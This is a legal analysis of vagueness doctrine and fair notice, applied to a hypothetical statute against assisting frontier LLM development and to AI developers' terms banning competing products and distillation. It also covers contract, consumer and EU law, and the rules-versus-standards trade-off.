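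The Flipside, a shop that sold records, jewellery and smoking accessories, sued before the village had enforced the ordinance. An appeals court sided with the shop, worrying that the village might prosecute someone for selling paper clips next to Rolling Stone magazine. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a challenger who wanted a business regulation struck down for everyone had to show that it was too vague in all its applications. The Flipside sold roach clips and displayed pipes beside a book called *Marijuana Grower's Guide*, so the ordinance clearly covered at least some of its business.

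The Court gave several reasons for being less strict with business regulation. Such laws often deal with a narrow subject, and firms have to plan, so they can be expected to read the relevant law before they act. Firms may also be able to ask officials what the law means. The consequences of a mistake are less severe when the penalties are civil. A law that punishes only deliberate conduct is also less likely to punish people who break it by accident. The Court thought "marketed for use" was especially clear because a shop can hardly market a pipe for drug use unintentionally.

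Expert knowledge also made the guidelines less vague. The appeals court had objected that they never defined "roach clip", but the Supreme Court said the term was clear enough in the trade and that a shop could look it up. It agreed that the word "paraphernalia" alone would give little warning. Experts can supply the meaning of a technical term that their trade uses consistently, but they would have to guess at the limits of a broad category.

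Being able to ask for clarification helped The Flipside less than the Court's reasoning suggests. The village had a formal procedure for requesting an interpretation, and nobody had used it for this ordinance. But the owner had asked the village attorney which items the ordinance covered. The attorney told him to remove the goods in one section of the shop "for his protection". The owner removed pipes and rolling papers, but also key chains, earrings and glove stretchers. Such a cautious answer doesn't clarify the law and may lead a business to stop selling goods that the law permits.

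The Court also saw a real risk of unfair enforcement, since the village's attorney, president and police chief had shown confusion about some items. It let the ordinance stand because nobody had yet applied it and the village could still adopt clearer rules. Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* proposes replacing the *Hoffman Estates* framework, under which the required precision varies with the kind of law.

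### Why "expert advice" was clear enough

Most of the considerations that favoured the village were missing in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the law was criminal and affected speech. It forbids knowingly giving "material support or resources" to a foreign terrorist organization, which includes "training", "expert advice or assistance", "service" and "personnel". The Humanitarian Law Project, a human rights group, wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group in Turkey, to resolve disputes through international law and to petition the United Nations. The human rights group and several other plaintiffs had been suing since 1998, and lower courts had repeatedly found some of the quoted terms too vague.

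While the case was pending, Congress defined training as teaching "a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge", and expert advice as advice based on "scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge". The plaintiffs argued that these were still matters of degree and asked whether a geography course would count as training. The Supreme Court considered the example irrelevant because they did not plan to teach geography. They planned to teach the PKK to petition the United Nations, which clearly fell within the definitions, and had themselves described their plans as training and expert advice. People whose own conduct is plainly covered by a law cannot defeat it by showing that it is unclear how the law applies to someone else.

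The appeals court had treated the words as vague partly because they covered protected speech. The Supreme Court treated vagueness and free speech as separate questions, since a law can clearly forbid speech and still violate the right to free speech. It then rejected the free-speech claim as well. Three justices dissented because they thought the plaintiffs' peaceful advocacy deserved protection.

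The Court also relied on the word "knowingly", which meant that a supporter had to know that the group was a designated terrorist organization or had engaged in terrorism. This requirement is fairly easy to apply because the Secretary of State designates the groups, and anyone can check whether the PKK is among them. Congress also made clear that people who act entirely independently of a group do not count as its personnel. The law could describe the forbidden help rather loosely because it was much more precise about whom people may not help.

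### A statute against assisting "frontier LLM development"

Suppose Congress passed a law that no one may "assist frontier LLM development", with a large civil fine for violations and no definitions. An engineer who helps a leading laboratory pretrain its next flagship model has broken this law on any reading, so the phrase clearly covers some conduct, unlike "annoying". A challenger could reply that after *Johnson* a few clear cases no longer guarantee that a law is valid. But the Court objected in *Johnson* largely because the statute made judges assess an imagined version of a crime, and this law would apply to real projects.

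The law looks like the business regulation in *Hoffman Estates* because it would mainly affect companies that plan expensive training runs months ahead and can pay lawyers to study it. But "assist" would also cover a doctoral student who answers a technical question on a public forum, or a volunteer who maintains free software that laboratories use, and neither can be expected to hire a lawyer first.

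Engineers know what an LLM is and what pretraining involves, just as shopkeepers knew what a roach clip was. They also use the word "frontier", but it is more like the "current rate" of wages in the Oklahoma law at issue in *Connally*, because it describes a position in a ranking that keeps changing. An attempt to match Fable 5 was surely frontier work in June 2026, but after two successors, experts could disagree about whether it still is, and about whether the frontier includes only the best model, the best ten or everything released in the past year. The word "assist" adds a second uncertainty, as "locality" did in *Connally*. The statute doesn't contain a better definition, though one may be possible.

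As written, the law has no knowledge requirement, though a court might read one into it. That would protect a chip supplier who had no idea what a customer was building. It would help a researcher much less if they knew every detail of a project but still could not tell whether it counts as frontier development. The supporters in *Humanitarian Law Project* had to know a fact about a group, whereas this researcher would have to know the answer to the legal question.

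If researchers could ask an agency what the law prohibits and get a specific, binding answer within a week or two, the law would be much easier to defend. Without such a procedure, they would have to guess. They might also be reluctant to send the government their unpublished plans, and an agency might protect itself by telling them to drop everything that looked risky, as the village attorney told The Flipside to do.

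Under existing doctrine, a law is more likely to survive a vagueness challenge if its penalty is a civil fine, though that could change if more justices adopt Gorsuch's view. If Congress made the offence a crime, courts would require a more precise definition of it. A fine large enough to close a small laboratory falls somewhere in between, and a court might consider its severity rather than its civil label.

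The challengers' best argument is that a ban on assisting frontier development restricts speech. People often assist research by explaining something, and the Supreme Court treated expert advice as speech in *Humanitarian Law Project*. The government won that case, but the law there covered only speech directed to, or coordinated with, groups that the speaker knew to be terrorist organizations. A ban on assisting frontier development could apply to a published paper that any laboratory might read, and its author would have no list of prohibited recipients to check.

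**Enforcement.** Many people assist frontier development in some sense, including the electricians who wire data centres. Nothing in the text would stop officials from pursuing a company they dislike and ignoring its rivals. The government would answer that an agency could publish guidelines before bringing cases, and the Court accepted a similar answer in *Hoffman Estates*. That answer would be less convincing after several years of uneven enforcement, or if the agency kept its guidelines secret, as Chicago did.

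If Congress added Anthropic's three original examples (pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and the design of ML accelerators), the core of the prohibition would be much clearer. An engineer building a pretraining pipeline for a leading laboratory could hardly claim to be surprised that the law applied. A court could also infer from what the examples have in common that the law covers only the engineering behind very large training runs, which would exclude the electrician and probably the student on the forum.

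Anthropic's three examples would help little in borderline cases because they don't specify a size. A student can write a pretraining pipeline for a tiny language model that runs on one chip, and a weather service may need distributed training infrastructure for a forecasting model that isn't an LLM. The examples also don't settle whether fine-tuning, safety testing or filtering training data counts. Unlike the village's guidelines, which identified white paper as safe for shops, they don't identify anything that is permitted.

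A leading laboratory would probably lose a challenge to the civil version of this statute, even without the examples, because the statute's words clearly cover its main work. A university group training a mid-sized model would have a good chance of defeating a fine, since its project is one of the disputed cases. If Congress made violating the ban a crime with no knowledge requirement, a court could well strike down the whole law, as the Supreme Court did in *Morales*.

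## Does any law require a private company's terms to be clear?

A researcher could challenge a federal statute against assisting "frontier LLM development" as unconstitutionally vague, but could not challenge Anthropic's own rules on that ground for using the same phrase. Vagueness doctrine rests on the guarantee of due process, and under the state-action doctrine, US courts apply that guarantee to a private party only if it acts as the state.

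A private body can count as the state only in narrow circumstances: if it performs a function that governments have traditionally performed alone, if the government compels it to act, or if the two act jointly. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a non-profit running public-access television channels in New York was a private actor, even though the city had chosen it to run them. A federal appeals court relied on that decision in *Prager University v. Google* (2020), when it held that the size of YouTube's audience did not make it a public institution. Answering programming questions has never been a function that only governments perform, so Anthropic is clearly a private actor too. That could change if an agency ordered a developer to block frontier research, because a blocked customer could then challenge the order.

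Vagueness doctrine also comes back if the state punishes people for breaking a company's terms.

### When the state punishes a breach of private terms

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or beyond what is authorized. Companies often use their terms of service to set who may use their computers, so prosecutors have argued that a user who breaks the terms commits a crime.

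In *United States v. Drew* (2009), federal prosecutors in the Central District of California treated a breach of a website's terms as a crime. According to the indictment, Lori Drew and others created a MySpace profile for an invented 16-year-old boy. They used it to befriend and then reject Megan Meier, a 13-year-old former classmate of Drew's daughter, who died by suicide that day. A jury acquitted Drew of the felony of unauthorized access to inflict emotional distress, but convicted her of misdemeanour unauthorized access. The government conceded that the access was unauthorized only because the fake profile broke MySpace's terms, which required truthful registration details and barred members from posting other people's photographs without consent.

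Judge George Wu partly agreed with the prosecution. A website's owner may set conditions for using it, and MySpace had told members that they were authorized to use the site only if they agreed to its terms. Deliberately breaking those terms could therefore count as unauthorized access. The other elements of the offence were easily met, because anyone who reads a web page obtains information from a computer connected to the internet. On this reading, every deliberate breach of such terms was a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

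Wu thought that ordinary people arguably had no notice that breaching a website's terms could be a crime. People who break a contract expect a civil claim at worst, and Congress had not warned them of criminal penalties. MySpace prohibited everything from crime to chain letters without identifying which breaches ended a member's authorization. It was also unclear how a criminal court should apply the rest of the contract, because either side could send a dispute to arbitration and, under California law, a breach does not automatically end an agreement.

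Wu's objection about who wrote the prohibition matters most for AI developers. If breaking a website's terms is a crime, the website's owner in effect defines that crime, and may define it badly. MySpace banned "sexually suggestive imagery" and "unfair" content from some profiles, decided at its sole discretion what was prohibited, and could change the terms by posting a new version.

Treating every breach as a crime would have removed some of the uncertainty, but Wu considered that worse. A lonely person who lies about their height would become a criminal, as would a parent who asks neighbours on the site to buy a daughter's Girl Scout cookies. Megan herself had broken the terms by joining at 13, when the minimum age was 14. MySpace had more than 400 million profiles, and without guidelines for choosing among offenders, prosecutors could pursue whomever they liked. The government replied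 that the law punished only intentional violations, but this did not separate serious breaches from trivial ones. Wu acquitted Drew, mainly because there were no guidelines.

The same reasoning would help an engineer whom prosecutors charged with using Claude to build "a competing product or service", since Anthropic chose those words and left "competing" undefined. But *Drew* is a single trial judge's decision, and Wu accepted that MySpace's terms could bind members as a contract. The constitutional problem came from attaching a criminal penalty to breaching them.

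Researchers have worried about the same penalty. In *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), academics who planned to test websites for discrimination, some with fake accounts, sued the Attorney General over the CFAA. The US District Court for the District of Columbia let part of their free-speech claim proceed, then ended the case in 2020 by deciding that merely breaching a website's terms was not a crime under the Act.

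The US Supreme Court removed most of the problem a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*, decided by six votes to three on 3 June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used a valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database for money. Justice Barrett held that people exceed authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. The Court warned that on the government's reading, "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens are criminals", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *SCOTUS Limits Reach of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021). Barrett's examples of conduct this reading would criminalize included embellishing a dating profile and using a pseudonym on Facebook, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*.

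The majority interpreted the words of the CFAA, so it did not have to decide whether the government's reading was too vague. The effect is much the same for a customer with a valid account, such as an engineer who uses permitted access to Claude for a forbidden purpose by asking for help with a rival model. The Act also allows civil suits, and Davis Wright Tremaine expected the decision to limit some companies' ability to use it to enforce restrictions on particular uses.

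The Court left open whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits, or whether only a technical barrier can. A developer might argue that its classifier is such a barrier, and that anyone who rewords a blocked request to get past it has entered a forbidden area. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) consider a similar argument about safeguards within models a stretch, because the user only asked a question and the model answered it.

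Someone who returns under a false name after a ban is in a weaker position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaking Facebook's terms did not by itself violate the CFAA, but that continuing to access the site after Facebook sent a letter forbidding it did. The letter plainly ordered a specific company to stop, which general terms of service rarely do.

### What contract law does about unclear terms

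Most disputes over a developer's terms would concern money or an account, so contract law would govern them. US judges rarely throw out a vague contract term and usually try to interpret it instead.

Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of US contract law, a contract fails for indefiniteness roughly when a court cannot tell from its terms whether someone has broken it or what remedy to give. Judges apply this test sparingly, particularly once both sides have begun to carry out the contract. A customer who has paid for a million API calls is unlikely to persuade a judge that there was no contract, and the word "compete" is clear enough for a court to identify some breaches.

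Vague terms matter more if a developer wants a court order. A federal judge who issues an injunction must describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail instead of referring to another document. An order to obey Anthropic's competitor clause would not be enough, so Anthropic would have to explain which products it meant.

If a term has more than one reasonable reading, a court may choose the one that favours the party who did not write it, a rule called *contra proferentem*. California courts use it only if the term is still uncertain after the judge has considered the rest of the contract and the circumstances. The term stays in force, but with the narrower meaning. The rule would help the biology student who uses Claude to train a cell-counting program, because one reading of Anthropic's consumer terms bans only competing models. It helps less with the word "compete", because a judge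 can decide one borderline case against Anthropic, but the next customer, with a different product, still has to guess whether it competes.

US contracts also contain an implied duty of good faith and fair dealing, which limits how a party uses any discretion the contract gives it. A developer that suspended a customer for "competing" when its real purpose was to force the customer to pay more would probably breach this duty and owe damages. But courts generally will not use good faith to forbid what a contract expressly allows. In *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development California* (1992), a tenant asked to sublet its office space at a profit. The landlord ended the lease to take the profit itself, and the California Supreme Court allowed this because the lease expressly permitted it.

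Anthropic's right to end a business contract for convenience with 30 days' notice would probably get similar treatment. A sudden suspension is easier to challenge because Anthropic must "reasonably" believe that the customer is in breach. But to recover its losses, the customer would still have to overcome Anthropic's disclaimer of liability for them.

### Competition and consumer law

In California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code voids a contract to the extent that it restrains anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions. In 2008, the state's highest court seemed to make all such restraints invalid, however reasonable they were, according to *California Supreme Court Applies "Rule of Reason" To Section 16600 Claim* (2020).

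The court applied a more lenient test to contracts between businesses in *Ixchel Pharma, LLC v. Biogen, Inc.* (2020). Ixchel, a drug company, had a contract with another called Forward. Forward then reached a settlement with Biogen that required Forward to end the contract, and Ixchel sued Biogen. The court held that section 16600 applied to the settlement, but that judges had to assess it under a rule of reason, by examining whether the restraint promotes or suppresses competition in practice. Orrick's *The California Supreme Court Clarifies Section 16600 as Applied to Business Contracts* (2020) notes that the court did not extend this approach to agreements with employees or with people who sell a business.

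*Ixchel* makes a competitor clause harder to challenge. Anthropic forbids its customers to use Claude to compete with it, but they can still compete using another company's model. A court would consider how strong Anthropic's market position is and how much competition the clause actually prevents. Clarity matters indirectly, because the clause could restrain more trade if "compete" covers more products. A developer defending its clause might have to argue for a narrower meaning than the one it uses when it closes accounts.

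US consumer law mostly requires companies to be truthful rather than precise. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to their decisions. Vagueness alone doesn't make a clause deceptive.

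The FTC would have had a better case against the hidden safeguard that Anthropic first planned for Fable 5. In the launch announcement, Anthropic promised to notify users when the other safeguards applied but did not mention this one, which appeared only in the system card. The FTC has long maintained that fine print does not cure a misleading headline. Anthropic could have replied that it published the system card on the day of release, and that the safeguard affected too few requests to change most people's choice of model.

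If the FTC proves deception, it can order a company to stop. Customers cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves, but in California they can sue under the state's unfair competition law if they have lost money or property.

### European rules on unclear terms

EU law demands clear terms more directly, but the main rules were not written for a business that buys access to a model.

| EU law | What companies must do | What follows if they don't | Does it cover a business buying API access? | Status |
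|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Contract Terms Directive (1993) | write terms in plain, intelligible language | courts read doubtful terms in the consumer's favour; unfair terms do not bind the consumer | no | in force |
| Digital Services Act, Article 14 (2022) | describe restrictions on users' content clearly, and apply them objectively and proportionately | fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | probably not | in force, fully applicable since February 2024 |
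| Platform-to-Business Regulation (2019) | write plain terms that give the grounds for suspension | the offending terms are void | no, unless the business sells through the developer's platform | applicable since July 2020; the European Commission proposed repeal in November 2025 |

The Unfair Contract Terms Directive protects individuals acting outside their trade or profession. It covers a scientist who pays for Claude to help with a hobby, but not one who uses the API for an employer. It lists terms that may be unfair, including any that give the supplier the exclusive right to interpret the contract. Member states may go further, and German courts also require standard terms between businesses to be clear, though this helps a company only if German law governs its contract.

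The Digital Services Act protects business users as well as individuals, but it regulates intermediary services, which transmit or store information that other people provide. A language model generates a new answer to each question, so an API that returns those answers seems to fall outside the definition. A chatbot's web search, or a page where users publish what they have made with the chatbot, comes closer to meeting it. Even for those services, Article 14 concerns restrictions on the information that users provide, and a ban on using the answers to build a rival product is hard to describe as such a restriction.

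The Platform-to-Business Regulation protects firms that reach consumers through another company's marketplace or app store. It could cover a company that offers an app inside a chatbot, if the chatbot's developer runs a directory where consumers find such apps. A company that builds Claude into its own software and sells that software itself is just Anthropic's customer, so the proposed repeal of the regulation would make little difference to it.

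### Can developers enforce competitor clauses in court?

Clarity matters less if a competitor clause doesn't bind the customer. Henderson and Lemley, a computer scientist and a law professor, argue that US courts may well refuse to enforce such clauses, and most of their argument applies even to a perfectly precise clause.

Software companies often enforce a licence through copyright, because a customer needs permission to copy the program and loses that permission by breaking the conditions. Developers can't do this with a model's answers. The US Copyright Office took the position in March 2023 that a work needs a human author, so text that a model writes in response to a prompt generally has no copyright. Several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also transfer to the customer whatever rights they have in the output. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, raises the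 same difficulty about Anthropic's complaint that rivals had learned from Claude through millions of queries, since it is unclear what the rivals stole if nobody owns the answers.

The contract itself is a matter of state law. The federal Copyright Act overrides, or preempts, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, so companies cannot use state law to claim a monopoly that Congress withheld. Courts disagree about whether this applies to contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court held that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright, because an ordinary contract binds only the people who agree to it. In 2022, another appeals court sided with Google against Genius, a website that transcribes song lyrics it does not own. Genius had forbidden visitors to copy its transcriptions, and the court held that the Copyright Act preempted its claim. Henderson and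 Lemley consider distillation almost exactly the same situation.

They rely even more on *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data had collected and sold public posts from X, formerly Twitter. William Alsup, a federal judge in California, rejected X's attempt to stop this through its terms and wrote that X was trying to entrench "its own private copyright system". By that reasoning, a developer could not use its terms to control answers in which it has no copyright.

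The preemption argument is fairly strong against a ban on training with outputs, like SpaceXSI's. It is weaker against Anthropic's ban on using the service to build a competing product, because an engineer can follow Claude's advice on a failing training run without copying anything. Alsup also stressed that he was not considering a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties, the kind a large laboratory might sign. Henderson and Lemley concede that no court has directly decided whether machine-written text falls within the area that the Copyright Act reserves for federal law. Courts do sometimes enforce terms against copying. In 2022, another judge of Alsup's court held that hiQ, a data company, had breached LinkedIn's terms by scraping its site.

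A contract also doesn't bind outsiders. If a customer posts 100,000 of Claude's answers online, a rival that never opened an account can train on them without breaching anything. The developer could pursue the customer, but developers generally allow people to share outputs, and few individuals could pay for the harm. This is a serious gap in any ban on distillation. It matters less for research help, because a rival with a question about its own training run has to ask the model directly or find a customer who will.

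Henderson and Lemley also appeal to competition policy. US courts give companies wide freedom to choose their customers, but are more suspicious of a company that deals only with those who promise not to compete. In *Lasercomb America v. Reynolds* (1990), an appeals court refused to enforce a software company's copyright because its standard licence barred customers from developing rival software for 99 years. Henderson and Lemley conclude that competitor clauses are the least likely of AI developers' use restrictions to survive. They also see some hypocrisy when a developer trains a model on the public's writing and then forbids others to train on the model's output.

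*Lasercomb* is only a loose match, however, because its licence stopped customers from competing by any means, whereas most AI developers restrict only what customers do with the developer's model or its output. Under the rule of reason in *Ixchel*, a California court might uphold a clause used by a small developer with many rivals but strike down the same clause used by a dominant one.

Henderson and Lemley wrote in December 2024 that they knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its use restrictions. Two years later there still appears to be no public lawsuit or ruling on an AI developer's competitor clause. Some disputes may have stayed private, since Anthropic arbitrates those with business customers.

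A developer may not need a court, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can close a customer's account without proving that the competitor clause is enforceable. Henderson and Lemley accept this for models whose weights the developer keeps private. A judge could reject Anthropic's claim for damages against a rival and still leave Anthropic free to refuse the rival service. Antitrust law seldom prevents such refusals. When hiQ argued that LinkedIn had broken antitrust law by denying it access, the judge found the claims implausible, although hiQ won a temporary order on other grounds.

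A classifier depends even less on the courts, because it acts before there is a breach to sue over. Doubts about enforcing the clauses therefore give developers a reason to rely on filters and account closures, and Henderson and Lemley recommend technical measures over doubtful contract terms. This has a drawback for customers, because a developer that sues has to persuade someone neutral that the customer's product competes with its own, while one that closes the account has to do so only if the customer brings a case. Anthropic's terms would cap the customer's damages in such a case at a year's fees.

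### Do private rule-makers owe people fair notice?

The law leaves developers fairly free to be vague with business customers, but they may still have a moral duty to be clear. The reasons for fair notice in *Grayned* do not all depend on the rule-maker being a government. A start-up that spends a year building on Claude and then loses access because its product "competes" has the same complaint as the bridge builders in Oklahoma, and could lose far more than a $500 fine. There is also a risk of arbitrary enforcement, and a developer has a motive for it that police officers usually lack, because the developer sells a rival product.

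In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller counted clarity among the conditions a system of rules must meet if people are to follow it. He thought that organizations other than states, such as clubs, churches and universities, also make such systems.

However, a company cannot imprison anyone, and its customers can usually go elsewhere. It can also choose whom it deals with, while a government cannot choose its citizens in the same way. A restaurant that turns away a rival chef who has come to study the menu does not owe the chef a definition of "rival". But the chef has lost only a meal, and the restaurant never invited other chefs to build a business on its food. Anthropic does invite companies to build products on Claude, and a laboratory that lost access to Fable 5 when it was new had no equal substitute.

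A developer's freedom to refuse customers doesn't justify vague terms, because the developer can explain a broad refusal as clearly as a narrow one. It therefore owes its customers some fair notice, and more when they have invested heavily at its invitation and have no comparable alternative. The notice need not be as precise as a criminal statute, because the penalties are milder.

Meta has voluntarily accepted a similar duty. Since 2020 its Oversight Board, a group of outside experts whom Meta funds through a trust, has reviewed decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. The Board borrows a test from international human rights law, which lets states restrict expression only in ways that are lawful, serve a legitimate aim, and are necessary and proportionate. Under the first part, which it calls legality, the Board asks whether Meta's rules are clear enough for users to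 follow and for moderators to apply consistently. US courts apply a similar test to statutes challenged as vague.

In January 2021 the Board overturned Facebook's removal of a post containing a quotation wrongly attributed to the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels. Facebook had applied a rule against praising or supporting dangerous individuals, but the user had meant the post as a criticism of Donald Trump. The Board ruled against Facebook partly because it had not explained to users what it meant by "praise" and "support", and recommended that it publish definitions and examples. Four months later the Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol, but objected that the suspension was indefinite, a penalty that Facebook's published rules did not contain. It gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty.

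Meta must follow the Board's decision about a particular post but may reject its wider recommendations, including those to define a term. The Board also deals with expression, and human rights law provides a test for that, whereas a dispute over a competing programming assistant is mostly about business. But an AI developer could let outsiders ask, as the Board does, whether a customer could have known from what the developer had published that the product was forbidden.

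## When is a precise rule better than a broad standard?

If developers owe their customers some fair notice, they must still decide how detailed a restriction should be. Legal scholars call this a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Both aim at safe driving, but a driver can confirm compliance by checking the speedometer only under the rule.

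In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, but they leave a standard largely open for a court or official to interpret afterward. By this test, SpaceXSI's ban on training AI systems with Grok's output is mostly a rule, because the company decided in advance that the new system's purpose doesn't matter. Anthropic's ban on building "a competing product or service" is a standard, because a customer who builds a programming assistant may not learn whether it competes until afterward.

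Under this definition, a rule can be detailed. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997) treats the amount of detail in a law as a separate question from the choice between rules and standards. The common complaint that rules are over-inclusive tends to rest on comparing a one-line rule with a judge's careful application of a standard. A 30-page rule might do as well as the judge if its drafters foresaw the same cases.

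Other scholars find the distinction vague. Clermont (2020), in *Rules, Standards, and Such*, proposes asking whether a law gives a checklist of yes-or-no conditions or calls for a judgement of degree. US civil procedure has both. Anyone who is at least 18 and not a party to a lawsuit may deliver the papers that start it, but a judge has to decide whether a request for evidence is "unreasonably cumulative". OpenAI's Permitted Exception also uses both. A customer can easily say whether it has distributed its model, but whether it "primarily" intended the model to classify data is a matter of degree.

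### Transparency, accessibility and fit

A yes-or-no test can still be hard to apply or fail to achieve its purpose. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the law professor Colin Diver divided precision into three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have a well-defined meaning that its audience shares, accessible if people can apply it to their own situation without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results the rule-maker wanted.

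Diver's example was a 1959 US regulation that barred commercial pilots from flying after they turned 60. He compared it with two imaginary alternatives, a ban on any pilot who posed "an unreasonable risk of an accident" and a set of tables that combined age, experience, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements. Everyone understands the age limit, but it grounds healthy pilots and may leave some dangerous ones flying. The ban on unreasonable risk seems to fit the purpose, but examiners would disagree about whom it covers. The tables might separate safe pilots from dangerous ones quite accurately, but they would mean a lot of work for everyone who uses them.

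Exceptions don't remove the difficulty. Exempting "reasonably healthy" pilots over 60 would make the rule vague again. Exempting those who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes would be clear, but that test has little to do with flying. Congress raised the age limit to 65 in 2007, which kept the rule transparent and changed only which pilots it treats badly.

A restriction on frontier development involves the same trade-offs. A ban on helping with any training run that uses more than 1,000 chips would be clear, but it would cover a large weather model and miss a rival laboratory that needs fewer chips. The term "frontier LLM development" describes Anthropic's concern more closely, but engineers would have to guess what it covers. A long list of chip types, model sizes and purposes might match that concern better than either, but a two-person start-up would struggle to use it.

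Diver also suggested how to measure the three qualities. A rule-maker could give hypothetical cases to a sample of people who must follow the rule. Agreement among them would measure transparency, agreement with the rule-maker's intended answers would measure congruence, and the time they took would measure accessibility. Diver thought this an expensive substitute for real cases, but an AI developer could do it fairly cheaply. It could show 200 machine learning engineers its published description and 30 sample requests, then ask which requests the description prohibits. If the engineers split evenly on a request, the wording is vague and the developer would have to add detail. If nearly all of them give the same answer and the developer intended the opposite, the wording is clear but wrong, and the developer would have to change the boundary.

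Such a test might also show that a standard is already clear to the people who use it. Diver noted that "unreasonable risk" would be as transparent as an age limit if every pilot took it to mean "older than 60". Someone who trains a rival chatbot on half a million of Claude's answers probably suspects, without reading the terms, that this breaches them. An obscure numerical limit could surprise more people than a familiar standard.

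### The break-even calculation

Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, treated precision as a choice about costs. Diver built on their approach and sorted the costs and benefits into four groups: how far people comply, how many cases the rule wrongly includes or misses, what it costs to write, and what it costs to apply. Extra precision usually makes a rule more expensive to write and cheaper to apply. It does not eliminate mistakes, because drafters may describe the wrong conduct in a precise rule, just as officials misapply a vague one.

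Kaplow showed why it matters how often a law applies. Lawmakers pay to write a rule once, but people pay to interpret a standard every time they need to know what it requires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs $500,000 to write and $4 per case in application and mistakes. A standard costs only $20,000 to write but $12 per case, because people need advice and officials need longer to decide. For *n* cases, the rule costs 500,000 + 4*n* dollars and the standard costs 20,000 + 12*n*. The two are equal when

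*n* = (500,000 − 20,000) / (12 − 4) = 60,000.

The standard is cheaper at 10,000 cases, costing $140,000 compared with $540,000 for the rule, but at a million cases the rule is cheaper, at $4.5 million compared with about $12 million.

Suppose technical change forces the developer to redraft the rule every quarter, while the standard can stay as it is. If every version costs the full $500,000, the developer spends $2 million on drafting in the first year, and the rule must cover 247,500 cases that year before it becomes cheaper than the standard. Redrafting would probably cost less than starting again, but a rule also causes more mistakes as it goes out of date. If its cost per case rises steadily from $4 to $10 over each quarter, the average is $7.

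| Invented situation, first year | Cost of writing the rule | Average cost per case under the rule | Cases needed before the rule is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version all year | $500,000 | $4 | 60,000 |
| Three redrafts at $100,000 each | $800,000 | $4 | 97,500 |
| Three redrafts at full cost | $2,000,000 | $4 | 247,500 |
| The same, with the rule ageing each quarter | $2,000,000 | $7 | 396,000 |
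| The same, with the rule ageing very badly | $2,000,000 | $12 | no number is enough |

A large developer can spread the cost of redrafting a rule over many cases, but this brings no savings if the rule becomes so outdated that each case costs as much to decide as it would under a standard. Rapid change is therefore a weak argument against rules if it only requires more redrafting, but a strong one if it often leaves them wrong between revisions. In Fon and Parisi's formal model, from *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, the best level of detail depends on how fast the law becomes obsolete and how much litigation arises under it.

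### Applying the numbers to AI models

Suppose a developer receives a billion requests a day and 0.03% of them fall in or near a restricted category, the share of traffic that Anthropic first expected its safeguard to affect. That is 300,000 cases a day. If a clear rule saved $8 per case, the developer would need 247,500 cases a year to justify a full redraft every quarter, and it would reach that number within a day. But $8 is far too high for most single requests, since an engineer who gets an unexpected refusal may lose only a minute. At 10 cents per request, the developer would break even after 19.8 million cases, or 66 days, but at one cent it wouldn't break even within the year.

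A competitor clause produces far fewer cases than an automated filter, but each can be expensive. In an invented example, 3,000 business customers a year each spend $2,000 on legal advice about the word "competing". A definition that halved that spending would save them $3 million a year. Precision can therefore be worthwhile in the clause as well as in the filter, and a developer deciding where to use it should count the money it saves as well as how often the restriction applies.

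Even a developer that knows these costs may not choose the form with the lower total, because it pays for the drafting while its customers do most of the interpreting. In the original example, suppose the developer bears $2 of the $12 per case under the standard and $1 of the $4 under the rule. A rule then saves it only $1 per case, so it needs 480,000 cases to recover the extra $480,000. Between 60,000 and 480,000 cases, the developer saves money by keeping the standard, even though the rule would cost less in total. Diver saw a similar gap between private and social interests as one cause of badly drafted regulations. Customers could in theory punish a developer by moving to one with clearer terms, but none of the four developers defines "compete".

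A developer that can't detect most breaches may have another reason to stay vague. *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) examines what people learn when a state doesn't enforce its laws. If the state ignores breaches of a rule, people can tell fairly clearly that it lacks the capacity to act. When it ignores apparent breaches of a standard, they can't be sure that anyone broke it, so some keep complying. A developer could also gain from this uncertainty, although some customers would give up permitted work as a result.

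Some prohibited uses also change faster than others. A definition of frontier work might need updating whenever a better model comes out, whereas a definition of distillation doesn't. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5.1 only twelve weeks after it released Fable 5, so those updates could realistically be quarterly. A precise rule therefore suits a ban on distillation better than a ban on frontier development. The rule can still be badly drafted, as SpaceXSI's is for the retailer that only wants to sort complaints.

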